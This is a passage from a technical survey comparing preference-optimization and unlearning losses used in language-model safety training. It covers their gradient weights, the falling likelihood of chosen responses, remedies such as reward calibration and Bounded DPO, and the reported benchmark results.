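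NPO gives the whole response a single weight, which can become small before most of the harmful text is much less likely. A long response can reach a large negative log-ratio through small changes to each token. If a response has 200 tokens, a log-ratio of −50 means that each token is only about 22% less likely on average, yet NPO has almost stopped lowering the response's probability. The log-ratio may also fall because one or two tokens became nearly impossible, a pattern that Im and colleagues saw under DPO. The weight would then shrink while the rest of the harmful text stayed about as likely as before.

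Zhang and colleagues built NPO for unlearning, where early relaxation is less of a problem. Unlike safety training, unlearning has a natural stopping point. It aims to imitate a model that never saw the text, and such a model would still give the text some ordinary, non-zero probability. Pushing the probability below that level makes the imitation worse.

NPO also has a push-up weight of zero, so it does nothing to keep good responses likely. Zhang and colleagues usually add a retain loss, which is an ordinary fine-tuning loss on text that should stay likely. DOOR, the method in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, adapts NPO to alignment by combining it with training on refusals.

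### How much more slowly NPO diverges

Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO moves away from the starting model far more slowly than gradient ascent. Their theorem concerns logistic regression, a simple classifier with two possible labels. It assumes that the model has at least as many parameters as there are examples to unlearn, and that the examples barely overlap. After t steps of size η on n examples, the distance from the starting model is, up to constant factors,

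$$
\text{gradient ascent: } \frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{NPO: } \sqrt{n}\,\log\!\Big(1 + \frac{c\,\eta t}{n}\Big)
$$

where c is a constant. Gradient ascent moves at a steady speed, while NPO's distance grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

A calculation for a single response gives a sense of the difference. Suppose the response's gradient keeps a constant norm, and each step of gradient ascent lowers its log-probability by 1. Solving the equation for NPO's shrinking weight at β = 0.1 gives these numbers of steps:

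| Log-ratio reached | Gradient ascent | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 10 | about 14 |
| −50 | 50 | about 760 |
| −100 | 100 | about 110,000 |

The two methods are hard to tell apart in the first ten steps, but in a run of ordinary length NPO almost never takes the response to −100. NPO keeps lowering the response's probability at a slowing rate, so how far it falls also depends on how long the developer trains.

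The theorem measures distance by how much the model's scores change on the examples being unlearned. How much the same change degrades the model on other text depends on how much the gradients overlap, and in a language model they overlap much more than the theorem assumes. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the language-model experiments used AdamW. AdamW's rescaling can partly cancel NPO's slowdown if the probabilities of all the harmful responses fall together. The cancellation is delayed because AdamW averages over many past steps, and a retain loss also reduces it by keeping part of the gradient large.

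### NPO and DPO on the same pair

Suppose that β is 0.1 and that training has raised the chosen response's log-ratio to +40 but left the harmful response's log-ratio at 0. The pairwise margin is 40, so DPO's sigmoid factor has dropped from 0.5 to 0.018, and DPO has almost stopped training on the pair. NPO's weight is still 1, because the harmful response is as likely as it was before training.

If the chosen response now has a log-ratio of −40 and the harmful one −50, the margin is only 10, so DPO's factor is 0.27, more than half its starting value. DPO therefore keeps lowering the probability of a harmful response that is already about 5 × 10²¹ times less likely than under the reference model, even though the chosen response has lost nearly as much log-probability. NPO's weight on the harmful response is 0.013.

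SafeDPO with Δ = 10 has a factor above 0.99 in both cases. It therefore keeps lowering the probability of the harmful response in the first case, where DPO largely stops, but it lowers it just as strongly in the second, where little further reduction is needed.

### Separate terms for chosen and rejected responses

NPO leaves out the chosen response. Other losses give it a separate term, so that a change in its log-ratio does not directly affect how strongly the loss lowers the probability of the rejected response. One such loss, designed for alignment, is KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after the psychologists who described how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO doesn't need paired responses, only a label marking each response as desirable or undesirable.

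Treating chosen responses as desirable and rejected ones as undesirable, the two weights are

$$
d_w = \lambda_D\,\beta\,\sigma'\big(\beta(\rho_w - z_0)\big), \qquad d_l = \lambda_U\,\beta\,\sigma'\big(\beta(\rho_l - z_0)\big)
$$

where σ′(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)). The reference point z₀ estimates how far the model as a whole has drifted from the reference model. KTO computes it from mismatched prompts and responses in the same batch and sets it to zero if the estimate is negative. The developer chooses λ_D and λ_U, which scale the push on desirable and undesirable examples.

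The function σ′ is bell-shaped and peaks where the log-ratio equals z₀. KTO therefore pushes less on a harmful response that has become much less likely, as NPO does, but it also pushes less on one that has become much more likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's contribution to the gradient vanishes at both extremes if the gradient of its log-probability stays bounded. They consider this useful against wrong labels, since an example that is very hard to fit may be mislabelled, but they acknowledge that KTO may also ignore hard but important examples. In safety training, a correctly labelled harmful response whose probability keeps rising would be such an example. However, its log-ratio starts at zero, so KTO would ignore it only if training on other examples first made it much more likely.

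The most direct way to build an asymmetric penalty into KTO is to set different values for λ_D and λ_U, the weights on each desirable and undesirable example. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving the desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, λ_U would be 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. For tasks such as preventing toxic text, they suggest that the undesirable examples may need more total weight. The recommended range comes from benchmarks of general ability, so it offers little guidance on how much more weight to give the undesirable examples in those tasks.

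Lu and colleagues also trained Llama 7B with KTO on their mix of harmful and ordinary responses, adjusting KTO's loss weights as its inventors advise. The resulting model was not nearly as safe as the ones trained with Lu and colleagues' own losses. They started from a model without instruction training, so the result may not hold in the usual setting, where the reference model already answers well.

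DIL-BCE, another alignment loss, comes from *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025). DIL stands for direct imitation learning, which aims to match the distribution of the chosen responses. BCE is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for a classifier with two labels. The log-ratio serves as the classifier's score, which should be high for chosen responses and low for rejected ones:

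$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DIL-BCE}} = \log\big(1 + e^{-\rho_w}\big) + \log\big(1 + e^{\rho_l}\big), \qquad d_w = \sigma(-\rho_w), \quad d_l = \sigma(\rho_l)
$$

The term for the rejected response is half the NPO loss with β = 1. The term for the chosen response is its mirror image, and it pushes that response's probability up more strongly as the probability falls.

The table compares the push-down weights, each scaled to equal 1 at a log-ratio of zero. It uses β = 0.1 for NPO and KTO, and z₀ = 0. DIL-UKL is related to DIL-BCE but estimates the ratio between two distributions differently.

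| Loss | Purpose | Log-ratio +10 | 0 | −10 | −50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Unlearning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NPO | Unlearning | 1.46 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.013 |
| KTO | Alignment | 0.79 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.027 |
| DIL-BCE | Alignment | 2.00 | 1 | 0.00009 | practically 0 |
| DIL-UKL | Alignment | about 22,000 | 1 | 0.00005 | practically 0 |

DIL-BCE stops lowering the probability of a harmful response very early because it has no small β to scale down the log-ratio. At a log-ratio of −10, the probability of each token in a 100-token response has fallen by only about 10% on average, yet the gradient is already close to zero. A developer who wanted stronger suppression could add a small β to the rejected term, which would turn that term into NPO.

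A loss with separate terms for the chosen and rejected responses can still weight them badly. Chen and colleagues also list DIL-LSIF, whose push-up weight is the exponential of the chosen log-ratio. If the chosen response falls to a log-ratio of −5, this weight drops to 0.007, so the loss barely pushes the response's probability back up. DIL-BCE's push-up weight at that point is 0.993. DDRO, a related alignment loss, has a push-down weight that goes to infinity as the rejected response's probability approaches twice its reference probability, and the loss is undefined above that point.

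Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO's bell-shaped weights with one-sided weights. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, once with KTO's usual loss and once with log σ in place of σ, which gives the loss the same form as DIL-BCE apart from β and z₀. With log σ, accuracy fell from 53.5% to 42.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 52.6% to 43.2% on the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. Both lower scores were close to DPO's. The bell shape seems to help on general preference data, where many labels are doubtful. It may matter less for clearly harmful answers, and these benchmarks don't measure how well a loss suppresses such answers.

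### Learning from harmful samples and the model's own answers

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, drop the human-chosen responses because many of them are themselves toxic. Their alignment method, distributional dispreference optimization (D2O), uses only the harmful responses from a human-labelled dataset and compares each with K answers written by the model itself:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{D2O}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\rho_i - \alpha\,\rho_l\Big)
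$$

Here ρ_i is the log-ratio of the model's own i-th answer, and α and β are both 0.1 in the experiments. Averaging over the K answers reduces the effect of a single harmful one.

Strictly speaking, D2O does not act on the harmful response alone, because how strongly it pushes that response down depends on a margin. But this margin is much harder than DPO's to increase without making the harmful response less likely. If the K answers represented everything that the reference model writes, their average log-ratio would equal minus the KL divergence from the reference model to the trained one, which is never positive. The margin could then grow only if the harmful response became less likely, and a pair with log-ratios of +40 and 0 would be impossible. In practice K is 11, and the model writes its answers under extra instructions to behave morally. Training can therefore increase the margin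 somewhat by making those answers more likely, but averaging over them still limits this effect.

Duan and colleagues tested D2O on Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, with about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. A reward model scored how harmful the answers were, and GPT-4 judged how often each trained model gave a better answer than the original.

| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Win rate over Alpaca |
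|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca) | 1.36 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 1.21 | 20.1% |
| NPO-type loss | −0.91 | 34.3% |
| DPO on human pairs | −1.02 | 32.4% |
| DPO, own answers as the chosen responses | −2.97 | 52.4% |
| D2O | −4.27 | 61.8% |
| D2O without the moral instructions | 1.09 | 21.8% |

Removing the model's own answers from D2O leaves the NPO-type loss, log(1 + e^{βρ_l}). Training with this loss reduced harmfulness almost as much as DPO, even though it used no chosen responses, so the human-chosen responses in this dataset seem to have contributed little to that reduction.

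Gradient ascent seems to have barely changed the model, although Duan and colleagues describe the result as catastrophic unlearning. Harmfulness was nearly unchanged, and the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, went from 38.61 to 38.63. Gradient ascent pushes at least as hard as NPO on any response that has lost probability, so the baseline probably used gentler settings. The comparison therefore does not show that NPO suppresses harmful responses better than gradient ascent.

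The last row shows how much D2O depends on the moral instructions. Without them, the model's own answers to dangerous prompts are often harmful, and training then makes some harmful answers more likely while suppressing others. D2O needs a model that can produce safe answers when prompted, though it doesn't need human-written ones.

### Pushing down logits instead of probabilities

Under a softmax, a model can make a token less likely either by lowering that token's logit or by raising all the others. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* that NPO damages models partly by raising the other logits. Their unlearning method, targeted preference optimization, keeps NPO's formula but replaces the response's log-ratio with the average change in the logits of selected tokens. The gradient then acts directly on those logits, with weight 2σ(β × average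 logit change).

In the four-token example, pushing down D's log-probability made A much more likely and B and C less likely. Lowering only D's logit by 1 instead takes A from 0.70 to 0.704 and B from 0.20 to 0.201. D still falls, from 0.01 to 0.004, but the other tokens gain the lost probability in proportion to their own probabilities, so the squeezing effect disappears, at least in the last layer.

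With this change, the loss can fall without the unwanted token becoming any less likely, because subtracting the same number from every logit lowers the loss but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Zhou and colleagues report about as much forgetting as with NPO, which suggests that training does not usually lower the loss this way.

Their method also lowers the probability of only the unwanted words, such as a person's place of birth, and trains the model to keep the ordinary words around them. ChatGPT-4 or a smaller language model picks out the unwanted words. Restricting NPO to the same words left most of the damage in place, because the ordinary words still became less likely. Adding a term to preserve those words stopped this. Choosing the words would be harder in safety training. A fact to be forgotten is often contained in one or two words, but instructions for fraud may consist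 entirely of ordinary words that are harmful in combination.

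## Does extra pressure on the harmful response stop the joint fall, and what does?

Extra pressure on the harmful response does not stop the chosen response from losing probability too, and can make it lose more. The outcome depends on the ratio d_w/d_l, where d_w is the weight pushing the chosen response up and d_l is the weight pushing the harmful one down. A harsher penalty on the harmful response leaves this ratio unchanged or lowers it. The remedies that work raise the ratio by pushing the harmful response down less or the chosen response up more. In safety training, either remedy may leave the harmful response more likely than the developer wanted.

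### What each penalty does to the ratio

A small step lowers the chosen response's probability when d_w/d_l is below ρ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖, the lower edge of the disentanglement band. For a given ratio, its probability therefore falls once ρ, the cosine between the two gradients, exceeds a threshold. The table gives this threshold for the first training step with β = 0.1.

| Loss | d_w | d_l | d_w/d_l | Chosen response falls if ρ exceeds (equal gradient norms) | The same, if the rejected gradient is twice as long |
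|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | never | 0.5 |
| SafeDPO, Δ = 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | never | 0.5 |
| DPO with coefficient 0.2 on the rejected log-ratio | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| DPO plus 0.05 × NPO | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| NPO alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SafeDPO has the same thresholds as DPO, because its safety margin changes only the size of the step. Doubling the coefficient on the rejected response halves the thresholds.

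A separate NPO term has the same effect at the start, but its influence changes during training. If the chosen response has a log-ratio of −20 and the harmful one −50, NPO's push has nearly vanished and the ratio is back up to 0.88. If the chosen response has a log-ratio of +20 and the harmful one is still at 0, the ratio is only 0.19, because DPO's push has weakened while NPO's has not. The ratio cannot exceed 1 in either case, so adding NPO to DPO never protects the chosen response better than DPO alone. NPO by itself lowers the probability of any response whose gradient has a positive cosine with that of the harmful one.

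Extra pressure is harmless when the cosine is zero or negative, and tolerable when it is small and positive. With equal norms and a cosine of 0.3, doubling the weight on lowering the harmful response's probability slows the chosen response's gain without reversing it. Pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer may often have cosines in this range, since Razin and colleagues saw the chosen refusals gain probability when they trained on such pairs. But Chen and colleagues found mostly positive cosines and do not report them separately for safe and harmful responses, so it is unclear how much extra pressure typical safety data would allow.

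Giving the chosen response its own term can counteract the joint fall. Under DIL-BCE, the ratio starts at 1, as in DPO. If the chosen log-ratio falls to −2 and the rejected one to −5, the ratio rises to about 130, and the updates go almost entirely toward raising the chosen response's probability again. In Chen and colleagues' runs, DIL-BCE mostly kept the ratio inside the band. Separate terms don't always keep it there. DDRO also has them, but its ratio left the band when Chen and colleagues used it to train Pythia-2.8B.

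### Chosen responses under SafeDPO

Cherednichenko and Klypa report that the probability of the chosen responses declined markedly under both DPO and SafeDPO when they trained Gemma-2-9B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. Equal weights on the chosen and rejected responses would allow this decline. They built the DPO pairs from the dataset's safety labels, so the safe response was presumably the chosen one for both losses, and the safety margin was the main difference between them.

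This is the most direct evidence on SafeDPO, but it is limited. Cherednichenko and Klypa plot the decline for only one model and only for the chosen responses, and they give no table of values. The plot therefore does not show how much less likely the harmful responses became, or whether SafeDPO achieved a better trade-off between the two declines than DPO did.

Cherednichenko and Klypa's setup may also have enlarged the decline. They fine-tuned the reference model on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, so the answers in PKU-SafeRLHF may have been unlikely from the start, but Kim and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on PKU-SafeRLHF before applying SafeDPO. Cherednichenko and Klypa also trained small adapter layers on a compressed copy of each model, with a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. That is hundreds of times the rate Chen and colleagues used for Mistral-7B, although the two studies'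 runs differed in other ways too.

### Reward calibration

The most direct remedy is to measure the two gradients and set the ratio accordingly. Chen and colleagues do this with reward calibration, which works with any loss that has a push-up and a push-down weight. Its target is the centre of the band, r* = ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖. If r is the loss's own ratio, the new weights are

$$
d_w' = d_w\sqrt{\frac{r^*}{r}}, \qquad d_l' = d_l\sqrt{\frac{r}{r^*}}
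$$

Dividing one by the other gives a ratio of exactly r*. With this ratio, a small enough step on one pair raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's for any cosine between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues prefer the centre to the lower edge because the ratio fluctuates from batch to batch, and the centre leaves the most room for error on both sides.

The table applies the method to pairs with a cosine of 0.8 and a chosen gradient of norm 1.

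| Norm of rejected gradient | Original d_w, d_l | Chosen and rejected rates | Calibrated d_w, d_l | New chosen and rejected rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | −0.6, −1.2 | 1.41, 1.41 | +0.28, −0.28 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | −0.6, −2.4 | 1.41, 0.71 | +0.28, −0.57 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | −2.2, −6.4 | 2, 1 | +0.4, −0.8 |

Calibration stops the joint fall in every row, but it also slows the rejected response's loss of probability to about an eighth to a quarter of its former rate. It also removes the asymmetry from an asymmetric penalty, because the gradients alone determine the ratio of the calibrated weights. In the last two rows, doubling the push-down weight multiplies both calibrated weights by 1.41, and an optimizer such as AdamW would cancel much of that increase. A developer who wants the strongest suppression that doesn't lower the chosen response's probability would have to aim closer to the lower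 edge and accept that some batches will fall below it.

Full gradient norms for both responses would take a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues estimate them from only the output layer, or the last adapter layers when they train adapters, and smooth the estimates over many steps. On Mistral-7B, the resulting band closely matched the band computed from all trainable parameters. Training took about 11.4 hours instead of 11.

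With calibration, the ratio stayed inside the band more often, and the probability of the rejected responses more often fell without a drop in the probability of the chosen ones. The benefit on general benchmarks varied a lot. The table shows average scores for DPO.

| Model | DPO | DPO with reward calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 26.91 | 28.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.26 | 36.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.80 | 45.28 |

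The large gain on Mistral-7B mostly reflects damage that calibration avoided, because a baseline entry, presumably the model before preference training, already scored 36.13. Plain DPO also scored 36.84 after two passes through the data, which would be surprising if the model had collapsed after one. The one-pass model scored near chance on three benchmarks, with exactly the same figures as a failed DDRO run, but scored normally on GSM8K. A fault in the evaluation could explain this pattern at least as well as likelihood displacement could.

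### Weakening the push on the rejected response

Bounded DPO, the method proposed in *Rethinking DPO*, limits how much the loss can fall when the rejected response loses probability. In the margin, it replaces that response's probability with a mixture: λ times its current probability plus 1 − λ times its reference probability. In terms of log-ratios, the loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho_w - \log(\lambda e^{\rho_l} + 1 - \lambda)\big]\Big)
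$$

With the recommended λ = 0.5, even a rejected response with zero probability adds only log 2 (about 0.69) to the margin. Any further growth has to come from the chosen response.

This also puts a lower bound on the probability of the chosen response. The expression in square brackets starts at zero and never becomes negative if the loss on the pair never rises, so ρ_w is at least log(1 − λ). For λ = 0.5, the chosen response keeps at least half of its reference probability. The proof is for a dataset with a single pair, whereas in ordinary training a step that lowers the average loss can still raise the loss on some pairs.

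Bounded DPO eases its pressure on the rejected response too early for safety training. The ratio of its upward push on the chosen response to its downward push on the rejected one, d_w/d_l, is 2 at the start, 8.4 when the rejected log-ratio reaches −2, and about 150 at −5. On a 200-token response, a log-ratio of −5 means that each token has become only about 2.5% less likely on average. Adding SafeDPO's margin would not help much. With β = 0.1 and Δ = 10, the loss levels off at a margin of about 100, and all but 0.69 of that would have to come from making the chosen response more likely, which would come close to memorising the safe answers.

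*Rethinking DPO* tests Bounded DPO by training Qwen2.5-0.5B on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 passes. DPO lowered the probability of both responses, while Bounded DPO raised the probability of the chosen response, lowered that of the rejected one, and stayed close to the reference model. In ordinary training runs, Bounded DPO also scored highest on IFEval, a test of instruction following. On Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 74.28, compared with 72.73 for DPO. Each configuration ran only once, so the smaller differences between methods may be noise.

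Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MaPPO*, weaken the push according to how close the two responses are in quality. A reward model scores both responses, and the loss multiplies the rejected log-ratio by the difference g, which lies between 0 and 1:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{MaPPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_w - g\,\rho_l]\big), \qquad \frac{d_w}{d_l} = \frac{1}{g}
$$

They derive this loss by adding a prior (an initial estimate of the rewards) to DPO's objective, and note that other priors would also work.

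One example is a question about how long a printer needs for 200 pages. Both answers are correct and almost identical, with rewards of 0.95 and 0.91, so the reward gap g is 0.04 and the ratio is 25. DPO lowered the chosen answer's log-probability from −14.3 to −121.5, while MaPPO raised it to −10.4. The rejected answer's log-probability fell from −43.4 to −443.2 under DPO and to −321.1 under MaPPO. Since the MaPPO loss hardly pushes down this rejected answer, most of its fall under MaPPO presumably came from training on other pairs. The rejected answer is also correct, so making it this unlikely has no obvious benefit.

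MaPPO would help least where developers most want to penalize harmful responses. A reward model that takes safety into account should score a refusal much higher than instructions for fraud, so g is close to 1 and MaPPO is nearly the same as DPO. A reward model that scores only helpfulness might rank the harmful response higher, which the formula does not allow for. The method seems better suited to pairs of two good refusals, where g would be small. Training on such pairs with DPO made Razin and colleagues' models refuse less often.

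MaPPO did well on general benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B-Instruct had a win rate of 30.56% with MaPPO and 18.24% with DPO. Lan and colleagues report similar improvements when they add the factor to other losses, including IPO and SimPO.

### ACPO and the rise before the fall

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, also multiply the rejected log-ratio by a factor, but they adjust it during training. They study models that process images and text, and argue that DPO makes such models rely less on the image. Their loss is

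$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_w - \alpha\,\rho_l]\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\beta\rho_w - \delta\,(|y_w| + |y_l|)}{\beta\rho_l}
$$

where |y_w| and |y_l| are the lengths of the responses in tokens and δ is 0.1. Training treats α as a constant when it computes the gradient, and in practice keeps it between 0.3 and 0.95. The ratio d_w/d_l, which equals 1/α, therefore stays between about 1.05 and 3.3. If the rejected response has lost probability, α is at its maximum until β times the pairwise margin reaches the target, δ times the combined length, and then shrinks.

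Huang and colleagues plot implicit rewards, which are β times the log-ratios, so with β = 0.1 a reward of +2 corresponds to a log-ratio of +20. The table converts their approximate final rewards to log-ratios and adds the pair from Lan and colleagues.

| Measurement | Loss | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, implicit rewards of +2 and −25 | DPO | about +20 | about −250 |
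| InternVL3, implicit rewards of +10 and −20 | ACPO | about +100 | about −200 |
| Printer question | DPO | −107 | −400 |
| Printer question | MaPPO | +4 | −278 |

Under DPO, the chosen reward in InternVL3 rose early in training, then declined markedly after about 1,000 steps. It ended at +2, so the chosen responses were still more likely than under the reference model. This decline from a peak is milder than the loss in the printer example, and a developer who compared only the start and end of the run would see no joint fall.

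ACPO kept the chosen reward near its peak and reached a slightly larger margin, but it suppressed the rejected responses less than DPO did. This is a drawback for a developer who mainly wants to make harmful responses less likely.

Huang and colleagues' explanation, that α shrinks once the model reaches its target, does not fit long responses well. For two 100-token responses, the target is 20, and the sigmoid factor has dropped to 2 × 10⁻⁹ by the time the model reaches it. Training on the pair has practically stopped by then, so shrinking α hardly matters. It can matter for short answers. With 20 tokens in total, the target is 2 and the factor is still 0.12 when the model reaches it. Their training data included multiple-choice questions, where such short answers are common.

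ACPO can also push least on a harmful response that is gaining probability. This happens when the rejected response has become more likely than it was under the reference model and the chosen reward is below the target. The formula then makes α negative, and the lower limit raises it to 0.3. Huang and colleagues designed α for the usual case, in which the rejected response has already lost probability.

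### Holding the chosen response up

The earliest remedies leave the push on the rejected response in place and add support for the chosen one. Pal and colleagues, who reported the fall in 2024, proposed DPO-Positive (DPOP) in the same paper. It subtracts a penalty inside the sigmoid whenever the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho_w - \rho_l - \lambda\max(0, -\rho_w)\big]\Big)
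$$

This is ordinary DPO while the chosen log-ratio is positive. Once that log-ratio turns negative, the ratio d_w/d_l jumps from 1 to 1 + λ. In the example with a cosine of 0.8 and a rejected gradient of norm 2, the band is 1.6 to 2.5, so any λ between 0.6 and 1.5 would reverse the chosen response's fall without raising the rejected one. A larger λ would temporarily raise both.

*Rethinking DPO* argues that DPOP's penalty does not change where the loss is lowest. With λ = 5, a chosen log-ratio of −10 reduces the margin by an extra 50, but the model can offset this by lowering the rejected response's log-ratio by another 50. In a toy experiment with four prompts and four possible responses to each, DPOP kept the chosen responses from losing probability but barely raised one of them, and responses outside the data gained probability. In the longer test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, however, DPOP worked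 about as intended. The chosen responses gained probability, the rejected ones lost it, and the model stayed close to the reference.

In 2024, Richard Yuanzhe Pang and colleagues, along with other groups, added to DPO a constant α (unrelated to the α in ACPO) times the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response. This adds α to the push-up weight and leaves the push-down weight unchanged. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, which *Rethinking DPO* describes as common settings, the ratio of push-up to push-down weight starts at 21 and increases as DPO's weight shrinks.

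A ratio that high can overshoot the band. CPO adds the same kind of constant, and in Chen and colleagues' runs it often made both responses more likely. This avoids a joint fall, but it would make harmful responses more likely. In *Rethinking DPO*, 100 passes with α = 1 also avoided a joint fall, but they drove the chosen responses toward a probability of 1 and the rejected ones toward 0, far from the reference model, which suggests memorisation.

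A smaller constant may work better for SafeDPO than for DPO because SafeDPO's own weights stay nearly constant for much of training. The table shows d_w/d_l for a supervised term with α = 0.1 and the usual β = 0.1.

| Pairwise margin | DPO | SafeDPO, Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| 50 | about 150 | 2.0 |
| 100 | about 22,000 | 3.0 |

Under DPO, the supervised term soon dominates. Under SafeDPO, the ratio stays near 2, inside the band in the example above, until the margin approaches 100. The safety margin would therefore keep a fixed supervised term in proportion. It would take an experiment to show whether this calculated ratio suits real pairs. The supervised term also requires the chosen responses to be safe, which SafeDPO's reordering ensures when the labels are correct.

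### Suan's loss on both responses

Cherednichenko and Klypa designed Suan by choosing the gradient first and then finding a loss that produces it. One part compares the two responses, and the other holds each of them near its reference probability:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{Suan}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} + \tau\Big) + \beta\sum_{i \in \{w,\,l\}} \log\cosh\frac{\rho_i}{2}
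$$

The first part uses the model's current probabilities, without the reference model. It gives both responses the same weight, P, which is close to 1 if the rejected response is much more likely than the chosen one and close to 0 if it is much less likely. The constant τ has the opposite sign to SafeDPO's Δ, so the loss levels off earlier. Cherednichenko and Klypa intend this to avoid training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

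The second part is the anchoring term. The function log cosh is zero when a log-ratio is zero and grows in both directions. A squared penalty would pull harder the further a response drifts, and could come to dominate training. The pull from log cosh levels off instead. With both parts, the weights are

$$
d_w = P - \beta\big(\sigma(\rho_w) - \tfrac12\big), \qquad d_l = P + \beta\big(\sigma(\rho_l) - \tfrac12\big)
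$$

With β = 0.1, the anchoring term can change each weight by at most 0.05. If both responses have become much less likely and P is still close to 1, the ratio is only about 1.1, which may be too low to stop the fall. As the model learns to rank the pair correctly, P shrinks and the ratio grows, reaching 3 when P is 0.1. If P drops below 0.05, the push-down weight turns negative, and training raises the harmful response's probability back toward its reference value.

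Minimising the loss for a single pair shows how far the harmful response's probability can fall. At the minimum, the chosen response has gained exactly as much log-probability as the rejected one has lost. The table uses β = 0.1 and τ = 1, the values Cherednichenko and Klypa recommend.

| Chosen minus rejected log-probability in the reference model | Final chosen log-ratio | Final rejected log-ratio |
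|---|---|---|
| −20 | +11.0 | −11.0 |
| 0 | +1.3 | −1.3 |
| +20 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The case in the last row could be common in safety data. A short refusal often has a much higher log-probability than a long set of instructions because it has fewer tokens. The pair then counts as solved under Suan, which leaves the harmful response about as likely as before, although training on other pairs may still lower its probability.

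In the Gemma-2 experiment, the probability of chosen responses fell under DPO and SafeDPO but not under Suan. Cherednichenko and Klypa also measured how often models gave unsafe answers to malicious requests. The table averages their results over eight models and four benchmarks.

| Training | Unsafe answers to malicious requests |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 41.8% |
| IPO | 26.1% |
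| Suan | 11.7% |
| DPO | 6.1% |
| SafeDPO | 3.6% |

DPO gave fewer unsafe answers than Suan in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, although the paper describes Suan's safety as superior. Suan's advantages are that it refuses far fewer harmless requests and gives more helpful answers. SafeDPO's low rate of unsafe answers calls for some caution, because several of its models produced much worse text.

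### Can a fall in the chosen response be harmless?

The table also supports an objection to all these remedies, because DPO and SafeDPO produced the fewest unsafe answers even though they made the chosen responses less likely, at least in Gemma-2. The chosen response is only one way to word a good answer, so the model can replace it with something equally safe. Chen and colleagues themselves say that keeping the chosen response likely is not always optimal. On Qwen2.5-7B, where the chosen response slowly lost probability under DPO, calibration raised the average score by only 0.48 points, which is within the measurement error of most individual benchmarks.

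A small fall in the probability of the chosen responses is therefore weak evidence of damage, though a large one is more worrying. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, Cherednichenko and Klypa's models averaged 4.3 out of 5 before preference training, 3.9 after DPO, 3.2 after SafeDPO and 4.4 after Suan. This fits the view that the fall harms the model, but Suan also trains more gently overall, so the experiment cannot show whether the fall made the models worse or aggressive training caused both.

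For safety, where the lost probability goes matters more than how much the chosen response loses. Of the remedies discussed here, Suan and the supervised term were tested on safety data. The supervised term prevented the drop in refusals that Razin and colleagues saw under plain DPO. Chen and colleagues trained on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses but tested general abilities such as reasoning and mathematics. Bounded DPO and MaPPO were also tested on general abilities, and ACPO was tested on image understanding and false descriptions of images.

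## How much pressure can a model take before its text degenerates?

Gradient ascent can ruin a model's text within a few dozen updates. NPO delays the damage, but keeping it small usually requires a retain loss, which is ordinary training on text that should stay likely. For losses with a margin, researchers have reported damage at settings such as Δ = 50 in SafeDPO or β = 0.01 in DPO, but the settings that cause damage depend on the learning rate, the model and the data. Degeneration also distorts safety results, because a judge that looks for harmful content will rate nonsense as safe.

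### Gradient ascent and NPO on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues compared the two losses on TOFU, an unlearning benchmark that Maini and colleagues released in 2024. TOFU contains 20 question-answer pairs, written by GPT-4, about each of 200 fictitious authors, so a model can know about these authors only from the experiment. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to make it forget some of the authors in ten passes over the answers about them.

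Zhang and colleagues measured the result with two scores. Model utility combines nine measures of how well the model answers questions about the remaining authors, real authors and general facts. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the model with one trained without the forgotten authors. They count the forgetting as meaningful if the p-value is above 0.05, which means the test detected no clear difference between the two models. A broken model tends to score below 0.05, because a model that had never seen the authors would still write fluent, wrong answers about them.

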